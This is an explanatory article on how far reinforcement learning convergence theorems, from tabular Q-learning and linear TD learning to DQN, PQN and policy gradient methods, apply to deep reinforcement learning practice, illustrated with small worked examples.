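# Does Reinforcement Learning Convergence Theory Inform Deep Reinforcement Learning Practice?

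## What convergence theorems promise, and what it would mean for them to inform practice

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. The early algorithms kept their estimates in lookup tables, and by the mid-1990s researchers had proved that some of these algorithms end up with optimal behaviour. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits that change with turning a mainly theoretical, small-scale framework into a practical tool, which engineers now use for robots, games and language models. Most of the proofs still concern tables or linear models. How useful they are to someone training a large network depends on exactly what they establish, and most of that can be shown with a task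 small enough to solve by hand.

### A task with two states

A fruit-picking robot works two patches, one poor and one rich. At each step it either picks or walks to the other patch. Picking in the rich patch always yields one fruit, a reward of 1. Picking in the poor patch yields one fruit half the time and nothing otherwise, an average reward of 0.5. Walking yields no reward.

This is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a task in RL. It consists of states (the patches), actions (pick and walk), a probability for every transition, and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so how the robot reached the rich patch doesn't affect what happens there.

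A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Comparing policies requires summarizing all future rewards in a single number, usually the discounted return, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on.

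In the example, picking forever in the rich patch is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, and picking forever in the poor patch is worth 5. Walking from the poor patch to the rich one takes one step and earns nothing, so walking and then picking forever is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The best policy in the poor patch is therefore to walk.

The robot does not know any of this at the start. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, finds the optimal Q-function, $Q^*$, from experience alone. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the agent changes one entry of its table:

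$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves towards the target in square brackets. That target uses another entry of the same table, which is called bootstrapping.

Every entry starts at 0, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The robot picks in the rich patch and gets a fruit. The target is $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$, so the entry for picking there rises to 0.5. When the robot picks there again, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1.45$, and the entry rises to 0.975. Later, the robot walks from the poor patch to the rich one. The reward is 0, but the best entry in the rich patch is 0.975, so the target is about 0.88 and the entry for walking rises to 0.44. Walking now has the highest entry in the poor patch, although it has never produced a reward.

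| State and action | Average reward | Next state | Q after three updates | Optimal Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor patch, pick | 0.5 | Poor | 0 | 8.6 |
| Poor patch, walk | 0 | Rich | 0.44 | 9 |
| Rich patch, pick | 1 | Rich | 0.975 | 10 |
| Rich patch, walk | 0 | Poor | 0 | 8.1 |

### Why the updates have a single limit

Suppose for a moment that the robot knew all the probabilities. It could then replace every entry at once with the exact expected target:

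$$(\mathcal{B}Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

$\mathcal{B}$ is called the Bellman optimality operator, and applying it repeatedly is called value iteration. $\mathcal{B}$ leaves the table $Q^*$ unchanged. A convergence proof must show that $Q^*$ is the only such table and that value iteration converges to it.

$\mathcal{B}$ is a contraction, meaning it brings any two tables closer together. If the largest difference between corresponding entries of two tables is $d$, then after applying $\mathcal{B}$ to both, it is at most $\gamma d$. The rewards are the same for both tables, so they cancel. The best entries for a given next state differ by at most $d$, because changing each number in a list by at most $d$ changes the maximum by at most $d$. Averaging over next states cannot increase this difference, and the factor $\gamma$ then shrinks it.

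The fixed point is unique because if $\mathcal{B}$ left two tables unchanged, the distance $d$ between them would satisfy $d \le 0.9\,d$, which is possible only if $d = 0$. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists and that applying $\mathcal{B}$ repeatedly converges to it from any start. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) also shows that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a sensible starting table, the error after $k$ sweeps is at most $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is exact for the robot when the table starts at zeros. The entry for picking in the rich patch starts 10 below its fixed-point value and takes 44 sweeps to come within 0.1 of it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the same accuracy takes 688 sweeps.

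Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the shrinking factor disappears, so the classical proofs need another condition, typically that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state.

### The tabular theorem

Q-learning cannot apply $\mathcal{B}$ because it lacks the transition probabilities. It uses the one next state it observed in place of the average over all possible next states. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, therefore described it as a stochastic form of value iteration, because each update is correct on average but noisy. A convergence proof has to show that the noise averages out without leaving lasting error in the estimates.

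Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, published the first detailed proof. For discounted tasks the theorem says that, with probability 1, every entry of the table converges to its optimal value, provided that:

- the MDP has finitely many states and actions, its probabilities stay the same, and the table holds a separate entry for every state-action pair;
- the rewards are bounded;
- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often;
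- for each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

The step-size condition requires the step sizes for each state-action pair to add up to infinity and their squares to have a finite sum. An agent that uses $\alpha = 1/n$ on the $n$th visit to a pair satisfies it. A constant $\alpha = 0.1$ does not, because the squares add up to infinity, and an unusually high or low reward keeps shifting the estimate by the same proportion no matter how many visits came before. Step sizes of $1/n^2$ also fail, because they add up to only about 1.64, so the estimate may not be able to move far enough to correct a bad start.

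The condition on visits matters more. Let the robot start in the poor patch with an all-zero table, always take the action with the highest entry, and pick when there is a tie. The first fruit lifts the entry for picking above 0. The entry for walking stays at 0, so the robot never walks. With suitable step sizes its estimate for picking converges perfectly well, to 5, and the robot settles for 5 when it could have had 9. Watkins and Dayan conceded that infinite visits is a strong requirement, but added that under their conditions no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less. (Some arguments in AI alignment rest on the same requirement.)

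Their proof uses an imaginary card game in which each card records one experience and the cards are stacked in order. To act, the player searches down from the top for a card that matches the current state and action, replays it with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise throws it away and keeps searching. The learner's table holds exactly the optimal values of this game, and the game comes to resemble the real task as the deck grows. The proofs by Jaakkola and colleagues and by Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, rely on the contraction instead. Tsitsiklis's proof also covers agents that choose what to try next based on what they have already seen, which almost all practical agents do but the card-game proof implicitly ruled out.

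In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) used the proof assistant Lean to produce the first computer-checked proof that Q-learning converges. Part of the motivation was that convergence proofs in RL are wrong fairly often; Zhang cites a peer-reviewed paper with a major result that was false, according to the paper's own erratum. The verified theorem covers an agent whose exploration policy never changes, with step sizes that shrink within a particular range of rates. Zhang expects that covering a policy that changes as the agent learns, which is the normal case in practice, would take a major extension of the framework.

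### What convergence does not include

The greedy robot shows that a learner can converge without becoming optimal. Which behavior is optimal also depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. For the robot, walking to the rich patch is the best choice only if $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5, and with a smaller $\gamma$ the same theorem would guarantee convergence to staying put. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that researchers usually train agents on discounted reward but report undiscounted scores, so the published scores don't measure the objective the agents were trained to optimize.

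Nearly correct values do not imply nearly correct behaviour either. Belomestny and colleagues report that if every entry is within $\varepsilon$ of its optimal value, a policy that always takes the highest entry can still lose up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The robot's task attains that worst case. An error of 0.2 in each entry of the poor patch can make the estimated values of picking and walking equal at 8.8. If the policy then breaks the tie in favour of picking, the robot gets 5 instead of 9, a loss of 4.

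Speed is a separate matter, and Tsitsiklis (1994) left the rate of convergence for further research. The "deep sea" problem shows how slow learning can be. It is one of the test problems in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), which are built to isolate single abilities of an agent. The agent starts in the top left corner of an $N \times N$ grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and only an unbroken run of $N$ moves right earns the reward of 1. An agent that acts at random succeeds in a given episode with probability $2^{-N}$. At $N = 10$ that is about one episode in a thousand. At $N = 50$, the largest size in the suite, it is about one in $10^{15}$, and the test allows 10,000 episodes.

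The tabular theorem does not cover generalisation. Each table entry is learned separately, so if the robot is put in a third patch, its table has no row for that patch, however similar it is to the others. The theorem also requires the agent to visit every state infinitely often, and a task that needs 20 yes-or-no facts to describe its state already has about a million states. Visiting every state this way is impossible when the states are camera images or paragraphs of text, which is why people turned to neural networks.

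### What DQN, PPO and GRPO train

Deep Q-Network (DQN), which DeepMind researchers used to play Atari games in a 2015 paper, trains a network to take in recent screen images and output a Q-value for each joystick action. Training moves these values towards the same target as in Q-learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the approach as keeping the Bellman fixed point as a guiding equation while giving up the exact table. To make this workable, DQN trains on random draws from a store of past experience, because consecutive frames are far from independent. It also computes its targets with an older copy of the network, because otherwise each update would move the target.

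Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, trains the policy itself. The policy network outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. A second network learns the value function, which is used to estimate the advantage, or how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. PPO gathers a batch of experience with the current policy, takes several gradient steps on it under a clipping rule that discourages large policy changes, then discards the batch.

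Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, adapts PPO to language models and removes the value network. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the language model. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and a grader scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. With that division, four answers that score 1, 0, 0 and 1 get advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four score 0, their advantages are also 0, and the scores provide no training signal.

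PPO and GRPO are not forms of Q-learning, so the tabular theorem would not cover them even if they used a table. They learn on-policy, from data generated by the current policy or a very recent version of it. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn about the best action while another rule chooses what the agent does. Singh et al. note that this separates exploration from control, at least in principle, whereas a convergence proof for an on-policy method must specify much more about how the agent explores. It is still useful to compare each algorithm with the classical assumptions.

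| Assumption | DQN | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite table, one entry per pair | No: one network serves all states | No: networks for policy and values | No: a language model |
| Step sizes that shrink at the right rate | No: usually constant | No: constant, or falling to zero when the run ends | No: usually constant or on a short schedule |
| Endless exploration of every pair | No: random actions continue, but a run reaches few of the possible states | No: the policy can all but stop trying an action | No: the model explores only answers it has some real chance of writing |
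| Stationary environment with Markov states | In part: the game's rules are fixed, but the network does not see its full state | Depends on the task: opponents or reward models may change | Yes with a fixed grader; no if developers retrain the grader along the way |

The last row is less clear-cut than the others. Text generation fits the MDP definition almost perfectly, since the next state is the old text plus one token. It has finitely many states, though with a vocabulary of 50,000 and answers of 1,000 tokens, a table would need about $10^{4699}$ rows. Atari fits worse than most papers imply. Castro finds that in the standard setup the agent sees a stack of four processed frames instead of the machine's state, and that the software clips rewards to between −1 and 1, so gains of 1 and 1,000 look the same. Changing the number of stacked frames changes DQN's scores a good deal, which should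 not happen if a single frame were a proper Markov state.

### Four uses for a theorem

The table above shows that the theorems' assumptions fail, so their conclusions do not follow. But people also look to theory for things other than guarantees. The tutorial *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges the gap between theory and practice but maintains that many modern systems draw on theoretical insight in their design. Showing that theory informed a system's design requires different evidence from showing that a guarantee applies to it.

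A theorem is a guarantee only when its assumptions hold for the system in use and its bound is tight enough to rule something out. For example, if returns can only lie between 0 and 10, even a correct proof that the error is at most 50 is useless.

Prediction is a less demanding standard. It requires only that a quantity computed from the theory before training tracks what happens, whether or not the theory's assumptions hold. Osband and colleagues give a small example in which agents had to remember a single bit for $N$ steps. One agent had a recurrent network, trained by passing error signals back through 30 steps. It did well up to $N = 30$ and was essentially guessing beyond that, as anyone who understood the training method would have predicted.

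Convergence theory informs design if its ideas make working algorithms better. This is hard to establish because many other factors affect performance. Castro argues that an algorithm's performance often depends more on its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) than on its mathematical properties, and cites earlier work in which DQN improved significantly when researchers just replaced one standard optimizer with another. An improvement can therefore be credited to a theorem only if it remains when the other settings of the algorithms being compared are tuned equally carefully.

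When an algorithm fails, practitioners can use a convergence theorem to diagnose the failure by checking which of the theorem's assumptions were violated. The theorem is useful for this if the check identifies the cause and restoring the violated assumption fixes the problem.

A convergence theorem that doesn't cover an algorithm can still inform practice in other ways. DQN replaces the table with a neural network, so its updates are no longer guaranteed to be a contraction and can diverge. But it holds an older copy of the network fixed while training the current one, much as value iteration holds the old table fixed while computing the new one. On the deep sea task, Osband and colleagues found that DQN scaled badly as the grid grew, while Bootstrapped DQN, a variant designed for efficient exploration, scaled well. The tabular theorem guarantees nothing about either algorithm, but its condition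 that every action be tried in every state infinitely often points to DQN's problem, which was inadequate exploration.

A convergence guarantee can also hold when learning is too slow to be practical. Tabular Q-learning with purely random exploration and suitably shrinking step sizes meets every assumption in the list on deep sea with $N = 50$, so the guarantee applies. Yet even at a million episodes per second, the expected wait for the first reward is about 36 years.

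## Learning values: the linear guarantees and deep Q-learning

The linear model falls between the lookup table and the neural network, and it is the kind of function approximation that theorists understand best. The designer describes each state by a short list of numbers, called features. The agent learns one weight per feature and estimates a state's value as the weighted sum of its features. A robot with a thousand fruit patches could describe each patch by its number of trees and the ripeness of their fruit, and would then learn two weights instead of a thousand table entries. Patches with similar features get similar values, so the robot can estimate the value of a patch it has never visited. However, an update made in one patch also changes the estimates for the others.

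### What converges with linear features

Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the value function of a fixed policy, without trying to improve the policy. When the agent moves from state $s$ to $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it computes the TD error $\delta$, which is the gap between the new target and the old estimate. It then adjusts the weights $\theta$ in proportion to the features $\phi(s)$:

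$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta\,\phi(s)$$

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the weights converge with probability 1 if the agent learns on-policy, from one unbroken run of the policy it is evaluating. For a finite task, the remaining conditions are mild: the policy must keep returning to every state, no feature may be a weighted sum of the others, and the step sizes must shrink much as they do in the tabular theorem.

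A linear model usually can't represent the true values exactly, so the theorem also bounds the error of the final estimates. This error is a root-mean-square average over states, weighted by how often the policy visits each one. If the best possible linear fit has error $\varepsilon$, TD learning ends with an error of at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\,\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, all true values then lie between 0 and 100. A best linear fit with an error of 1 gives a bound of 100, which any guess between 0 and 100 would satisfy.

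A footnote in the same paper gives a sharper bound, credited to V. Papavassiliou. For this version of TD learning, the multiple becomes $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, or about 7.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$. An error bound of 7.1 on a scale of 100 is informative. Both bounds apply to the same algorithm, so a vacuous bound can result from a loose proof and doesn't necessarily mean that the method is bad.

The bound also depends on how much the agent bootstraps. The update above is TD(0), which bootstraps after one step. The general method, TD($\lambda$), blends targets that bootstrap after one step, two steps and so on, and a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to those that bootstrap later. At $\lambda = 1$ the agent doesn't bootstrap at all, and the error equals that of the best linear fit. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy noted that agents in experiments had nevertheless often learned faster with smaller values of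 $\lambda$.

The proof is again a contraction argument, and it shows why the data must be on-policy. Each round of learning applies a Bellman update, which moves the values towards their targets, and then a projection, which replaces the result with the nearest function that is linear in the features. In the visit-weighted distance, the Bellman update for a fixed policy shrinks the gap between any two value functions to at most $\gamma$ times its size. The projection cannot widen the gap if it uses the same weights, which on-policy data supply automatically. With off-policy data, the projection uses different weights and may widen the gap by more than the Bellman update shrank it.

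This guarantee covers the evaluation of one policy. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy said that their analysis does not apply when the agent keeps changing its policy in response to its estimates, unless the policy eventually settles. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, Gordon proved a weaker result for changing policies. He studied SARSA(0), an on-policy relative of Q-learning, and V(0), the method behind the backgammon program TD-Gammon, and showed that their weights may oscillate forever but must end up in a bounded region.

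Theorists proved that TD learning converges two decades before they established how fast. *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Bhandari, Russo and Singal, 2018) derived explicit bounds for an agent learning from a single stream of experience. An earlier attempt by other researchers contained serious errors. The 2018 single-stream bounds hold only for a variant of TD learning that pulls the weights back whenever they grow too large.

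### A weight that grows without limit

A task with two states and one weight can show the danger of off-policy data. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) use this example, which goes back to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, to introduce their experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. State A has feature 1 and state B has feature 2, so with weight $w$ their estimated values are $w$ and $2w$. A leads to B, and B leads back to itself on almost every step. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0.

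Suppose the agent updates only state A. The target is $\gamma \cdot 2w$ and the current estimate is $w$, which gives

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma w - w) = \big[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\big]\,w$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, each update multiplies the weight by 1.098, so after 100 updates it has grown about 11,500-fold. The weight diverges for any $\gamma$ above 0.5, and a smaller step size only slows the growth.

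Each update raises A's value toward B's, but the two states share a weight, so B's value rises twice as fast. A table would avoid this problem because A's entry would rise to 0.99 times B's and stop.

Updates in state B shrink the weight. When B leads back to itself, the target is $1.98w$, the estimate is $2w$, and an update multiplies the weight by 0.996. It takes about 24 of these updates to undo one update in A. An agent that follows the policy spends nearly all its time in B, so it makes enough of these updates for the weight to go to 0. If the training data contain A and B equally often, the weight still grows by about 9% with every pair of updates.

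### The deadly triad and its first cure

*Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) had already given a counterexample that showed the same thing, and researchers still use it to test new algorithms. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved more generally that, for any fixed way of sampling states that ignores the task's transitions between them, TD learning with linear features diverges on some task.

These examples combine bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call this combination the "deadly triad" in their textbook. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* give the rule of thumb that any two are fine together, but not all three.

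This rule is too optimistic for neural networks. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also built a three-state task on which TD learning diverges with on-policy data. Their model is nonlinear and has one parameter. As the parameter grows, the model's values trace a widening spiral around the correct answer. Each Bellman update moves the values closer to the centre, but the nearest point on the spiral to the updated values lies farther out than before. They described the model as somewhat contrived and left open whether a neural network could fail in this way.

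DQN combines all three ingredients. PPO's value network also bootstraps, but it learns from on-policy or nearly on-policy data. GRPO has no value network and does not bootstrap, so it cannot diverge in this way.

Theorists found a way to prevent divergence in the linear case well before DQN. Ordinary TD learning moves an estimate towards a target but ignores that the target moves too. As Bhandari and colleagues explain, its updates are not gradient steps on any fixed error function, so they aren't guaranteed to reduce an error. Gradient TD methods, introduced by Sutton and others in 2009, perform approximate gradient descent on a fixed measure of error, whatever policy produced the data. In the two-state task with updates only in A, the error is $2\gamma w - w = 0.98w$. Gradient descent on half its square multiplies the weight by about 0.90 per update, whereas ordinary TD learning multiplied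 it by 1.098 at the same step size.

The guarantee came with slower learning. *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (Yao, 2023) reports that gradient TD methods stopped the divergence on Baird's example but converged very slowly, for reasons that nobody understood well. The two-state task shows one way this can happen. When B leads to itself, the estimate and the target differ by only $0.02w$, and the gradient of the squared error depends on the square of 0.02. Ordinary TD learning halves the weight in about 170 updates in B, while exact gradient descent with the same step size needs about 17,000.

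Van Hasselt and colleagues wrote in 2018 that remedies of this kind had mostly not been extended to nonlinear models and that few practitioners had adopted them. Practitioners could have had guaranteed convergence, at least with linear features, but they largely chose DQN, which was reasonable if DQN rarely diverged.

### How often deep Q-networks diverged

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured this on 57 Atari games. They trained DQN variants with 336 combinations of settings on each game, three times each, for about 20 million frames per run, which is too short to reach the best scores but long enough to see whether the values explode. Because the software clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, no true value could exceed 100 in size. They called any estimate beyond that "soft divergence" and used "unbounded divergence" only for values that grew until the computer could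 no longer represent them.

No run diverged without bound, but soft divergence was common and affected 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. The two-state task can behave the same way. When the researchers gave its model a second learnable parameter, the values first seemed to diverge and then converged to 0.

The experiment also tested whether intuitions from the tabular and linear theory carry over to deep networks. One such intuition is that targets with more steps before bootstrapping should be more stable, because in a table, one-step targets shrink errors by a factor of 0.99 per sweep and ten-step targets by $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90. Nobody had proved that errors shrink at all in this way for a deep network.

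| Change to plain Q-learning | Expected effect on soft divergence | Share of runs before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap after 10 steps instead of 1 | Less | 94% → 21% |
| Replay surprising experiences far more often (more off-policy) | More | 52% → 77% |
| Choose the next action with an older copy of the network | Less | 61% → 33% |
| Use a larger network | Less | 53% → 67% |

The third change reduces overestimation. Q-learning takes the maximum of several noisy estimates, which tends to select one that is too high. Using separate networks to choose the action and to evaluate it weakens this effect. Double Q-learning goes further by having the current network choose the action and an older copy, the target network, evaluate it. Double Q-learning's soft divergence rate was only about 10%. Target networks also helped on their own.

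Only the prediction about network size failed. Larger networks diverged more under plain Q-learning, though they also got the best scores. The researchers had expected them to diverge less, because a more flexible network would behave more like a table, with less interference between states.

Soft divergence was associated with poor scores overall, but some agents with value estimates around 1,000 still played well, presumably because the estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. The setting with the best median score used plain Q-learning without a target network, together with ten-step targets, a large network and uniform replay. Theory therefore did quite well here at predicting which changes would stabilise the values, but less well at predicting which agent would play best.

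### Target networks came before their proofs

DQN's designers introduced the target network in 2015 because it helped in practice. Suppose the agent in the two-state task updates only A and computes its targets from a frozen weight $\bar{w}$. The target is fixed at $1.98\bar{w}$, so $w$ converges to it. When the agent copies $w$ into the frozen weight, the next target is nearly twice as large. If it copies every 100 updates, the weight roughly doubles over that period instead of growing 11,500-fold. The weight still diverges, as van Hasselt and colleagues noted for this example.

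In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, published six years after DQN, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) proved convergence with linear features for several off-policy algorithms that can otherwise diverge. These include versions of linear Q-learning in which the policy that collects the data changes during training. The proofs rely on moving the target weights gradually towards the current ones, using two projections to keep the weights within limits, and adding ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights.

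In the two-state task, the penalty is what prevents divergence. If the agent minimises the squared error plus $\eta w^2$, each copy multiplies the weight by $1.98/(1+\eta)$, so the weight shrinks towards 0 once $\eta$ exceeds 0.98. This is harmless here because 0 is the correct weight. In a task with nonzero values, a penalty that large would also pull correct estimates down by about half. Zhang and colleagues therefore proved convergence to a regularised solution, which may differ from the unregularised TD solution.

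Engineers had adopted the trick before the proof appeared, and the proof covers a modified version of it. Osband and colleagues argue that theory often lags practice in difficult problems, and that researchers should not hold back useful algorithms until a full theory exists.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) analyzes DQN with the neural network included. It treats the period between updates of the target network as one round of value iteration. The algorithmic part of the error then shrinks geometrically with the number of rounds, as in tabular value iteration. A statistical part remains because the network cannot represent every function and the data are finite.

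They call the setting a slight simplification of DQN, but the simplifications matter:

- The training examples are independent of one another. DQN's replayed examples still depend on each other and on what the agent chose to explore.
- The network is sparse, meaning that most of its weights are exactly 0. Its remaining weights are at most 1 in size, and its outputs stay within the range of possible values. DQN's network is dense, and the soft divergence measurements show its outputs leaving that range regularly.
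- Each batch of data is large. Van Hasselt and colleagues used batches of 32.

The algorithmic part of the error is easy to make small. A 20-million-frame run in the Atari experiments was long enough for nearly 2,000 target-network updates. If each period between updates amounted to a full round of value iteration, an initial error of 100 would fall below one millionth. Any serious error would then have to come from the statistical part, which depends on the network and the data, and the analysis differs from DQN in both. Fan and colleagues' result gives a good reason why replay and target networks might help, but it does not guarantee that a particular DQN run will succeed.

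### Replacing the target network with normalisation

Theory has also influenced algorithm design. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, used a linear approximation to work out when a deep Q-learning update is a contraction. From this analysis they built a continuous control algorithm that needed no target network, and reported scores above or near the state of the art on standard simulated control tasks.

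A later example is the parallelised Q-network (PQN) from *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024). PQN removes both the target network and the large replay buffer. It relies on layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales a layer's outputs, separately for each input, to have mean 0 and a fixed spread.

Their analysis extends methods that Fellows and others published in 2023, and its central step fits in a few lines. Treat the outputs of the last hidden layer as features, and pick any direction $v$ in which the final weights might drift. Let $a = v \cdot \phi(s)$ and $b = v \cdot \phi(s')$. The bootstrapped target pushes the weights outward at a rate $\gamma ab$, and the current estimate pulls them back at a rate $a^2$. Whatever $a$ is,

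$$\gamma ab - a^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2 b^2}{4}$$

In the two-state task, $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, so the net push is 0.98, the growth rate found earlier. Off-policy data can make $b$ arbitrarily large compared with $a$. LayerNorm keeps the length of the feature list at 1 or less, so for a direction $v$ of length 1 the push is at most $\gamma^2/4$, or about 0.245 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A modest $\ell^2$ penalty on the final weights, as in ridge regularisation, is then enough to cancel this push, whichever policy collected the data.

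The earlier layers and the network's nonlinearity can also be destabilising, but Gallici and colleagues show that these effects fade as the network gets wider. They prove that, with LayerNorm and the penalty, every network of this type is stable above some finite width, though their theorem does not give that width.

A prediction of the analysis could be checked on Baird's counterexample, where LayerNorm with a small penalty stabilised learning. Most of the benefit came from LayerNorm, and the penalty made little difference by itself.

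PQN runs many copies of a game in parallel on a graphics processor and trains on the fresh experience, with targets that blend several bootstrapping lengths, as in TD($\lambda$). On ten Atari games, it reached a higher final score than PPO and trained in 1 hour instead of 2.5. On the full set of 57 games, it matched the median score of Rainbow, a more complex descendant of DQN, but needed somewhat more game experience. Rainbow takes around three days to train per game, and Gallici and colleagues report that PQN is about 50 times faster. In Craftax, an open-ended game, PQN with a recurrent network scored 16%, compared with 15.3% for PPO.

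Theory deserves some of the credit for these results. Removing LayerNorm clearly hurt the Atari scores, as the analysis suggests it should. But Gallici and colleagues say their work was motivated by earlier experiments in which normalisation had already stabilised learning without a target network. Theory helped explain that finding and gave a reason to prefer LayerNorm to batch normalisation, which lowered Atari scores when they applied it throughout the network. Much of the speed is an engineering gain, since PQN reached the same final score with a large replay buffer put back but took about six times as long. The choice of $\lambda$ also mattered a great deal, and 0.65 did much better than one-step targets.

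The guarantee does not cover the agents that produced these scores. The theorem requires the $\ell^2$ penalty, but outside Baird's counterexample the experiments used LayerNorm without it. It also assumes smooth activation functions, whereas *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), a later paper on Atari agents, describes PQN as using ReLU, which has a kink at 0. Finally, it assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, but PQN's policy changes throughout training. Gallici and colleagues nevertheless list convergence as an advantage of PQN over DQN and PPO in a comparison table, although it has been shown for an idealised PQN and not for the one that played Atari.

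PQN reached human-level scores in 40 of the 57 games. It fell short mainly in games that are hard to explore, where it still relied on occasional random actions to find rewards.

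## Policy gradients: global convergence proofs and measured gradients

PPO and GRPO, which developers use to train language models, are policy gradient methods. Such methods adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. Theorems about policy gradients are therefore closer to language model practice than theorems about Q-learning are.

### The estimator

The simplest case is a bandit, a task with one state in which every episode ends after one action. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, the expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,r(a)$. Its gradient, the direction of steepest increase, follows from the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$:

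$$\nabla J = \sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a)\,r(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\,r(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\,\big]$$

The last form is an average over actions that the policy chooses, so the agent can estimate that average by acting. After each action, the agent moves the parameters in the direction that makes that action more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward.

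In a longer task, the probability of an episode is a product of policy probabilities and transition probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the transition terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on $\theta$. The agent therefore doesn't need to know them. An action also can't affect rewards that came before it, so it gets credit only for later ones. *From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient* (2019) gives the resulting estimate from a single episode:

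$$\sum_{t} \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{t'} r_{t'}$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many episodes is the true gradient. It can be very noisy, and the usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the rewards. As *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) explains, a constant baseline doesn't change the estimate's average, because $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero. Suppose two actions give rewards of 100 and 101. Without a baseline, the agent strongly reinforces whichever one it tries. With a baseline of 100.5, it slightly discourages the first and slightly encourages the second. If the baseline is the value function, the reward term becomes an estimate of the advantage.

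The estimator gives a direction for each step but doesn't show where a series of steps will end. According to *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), the folklore guarantee for a long time was only that the parameters approach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. An agent that never finds any reward also meets this guarantee, because its gradient is zero.

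### What the tabular proofs guarantee

Most of the theory concerns tabular softmax policies. The table holds one parameter $\theta(s,a)$ per state-action pair, and in each state the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\theta(s,a)}$. The gradient is then a product of three quantities and a constant:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta(s,a)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\;\pi(a\mid s)\;A(s,a)$$

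Here $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$, and $A(s,a)$ is the advantage. A policy is optimal when no action has a positive advantage. But the gradient is also close to zero when the policy rarely visits the state or rarely picks the action, however good that action is.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that gradient ascent on this table nevertheless converges to an optimal policy. The theorem assumes exact gradients, training episodes that start in every state with positive probability, and a step size of at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$, which is about one eight-millionth at $\gamma = 0.99$.

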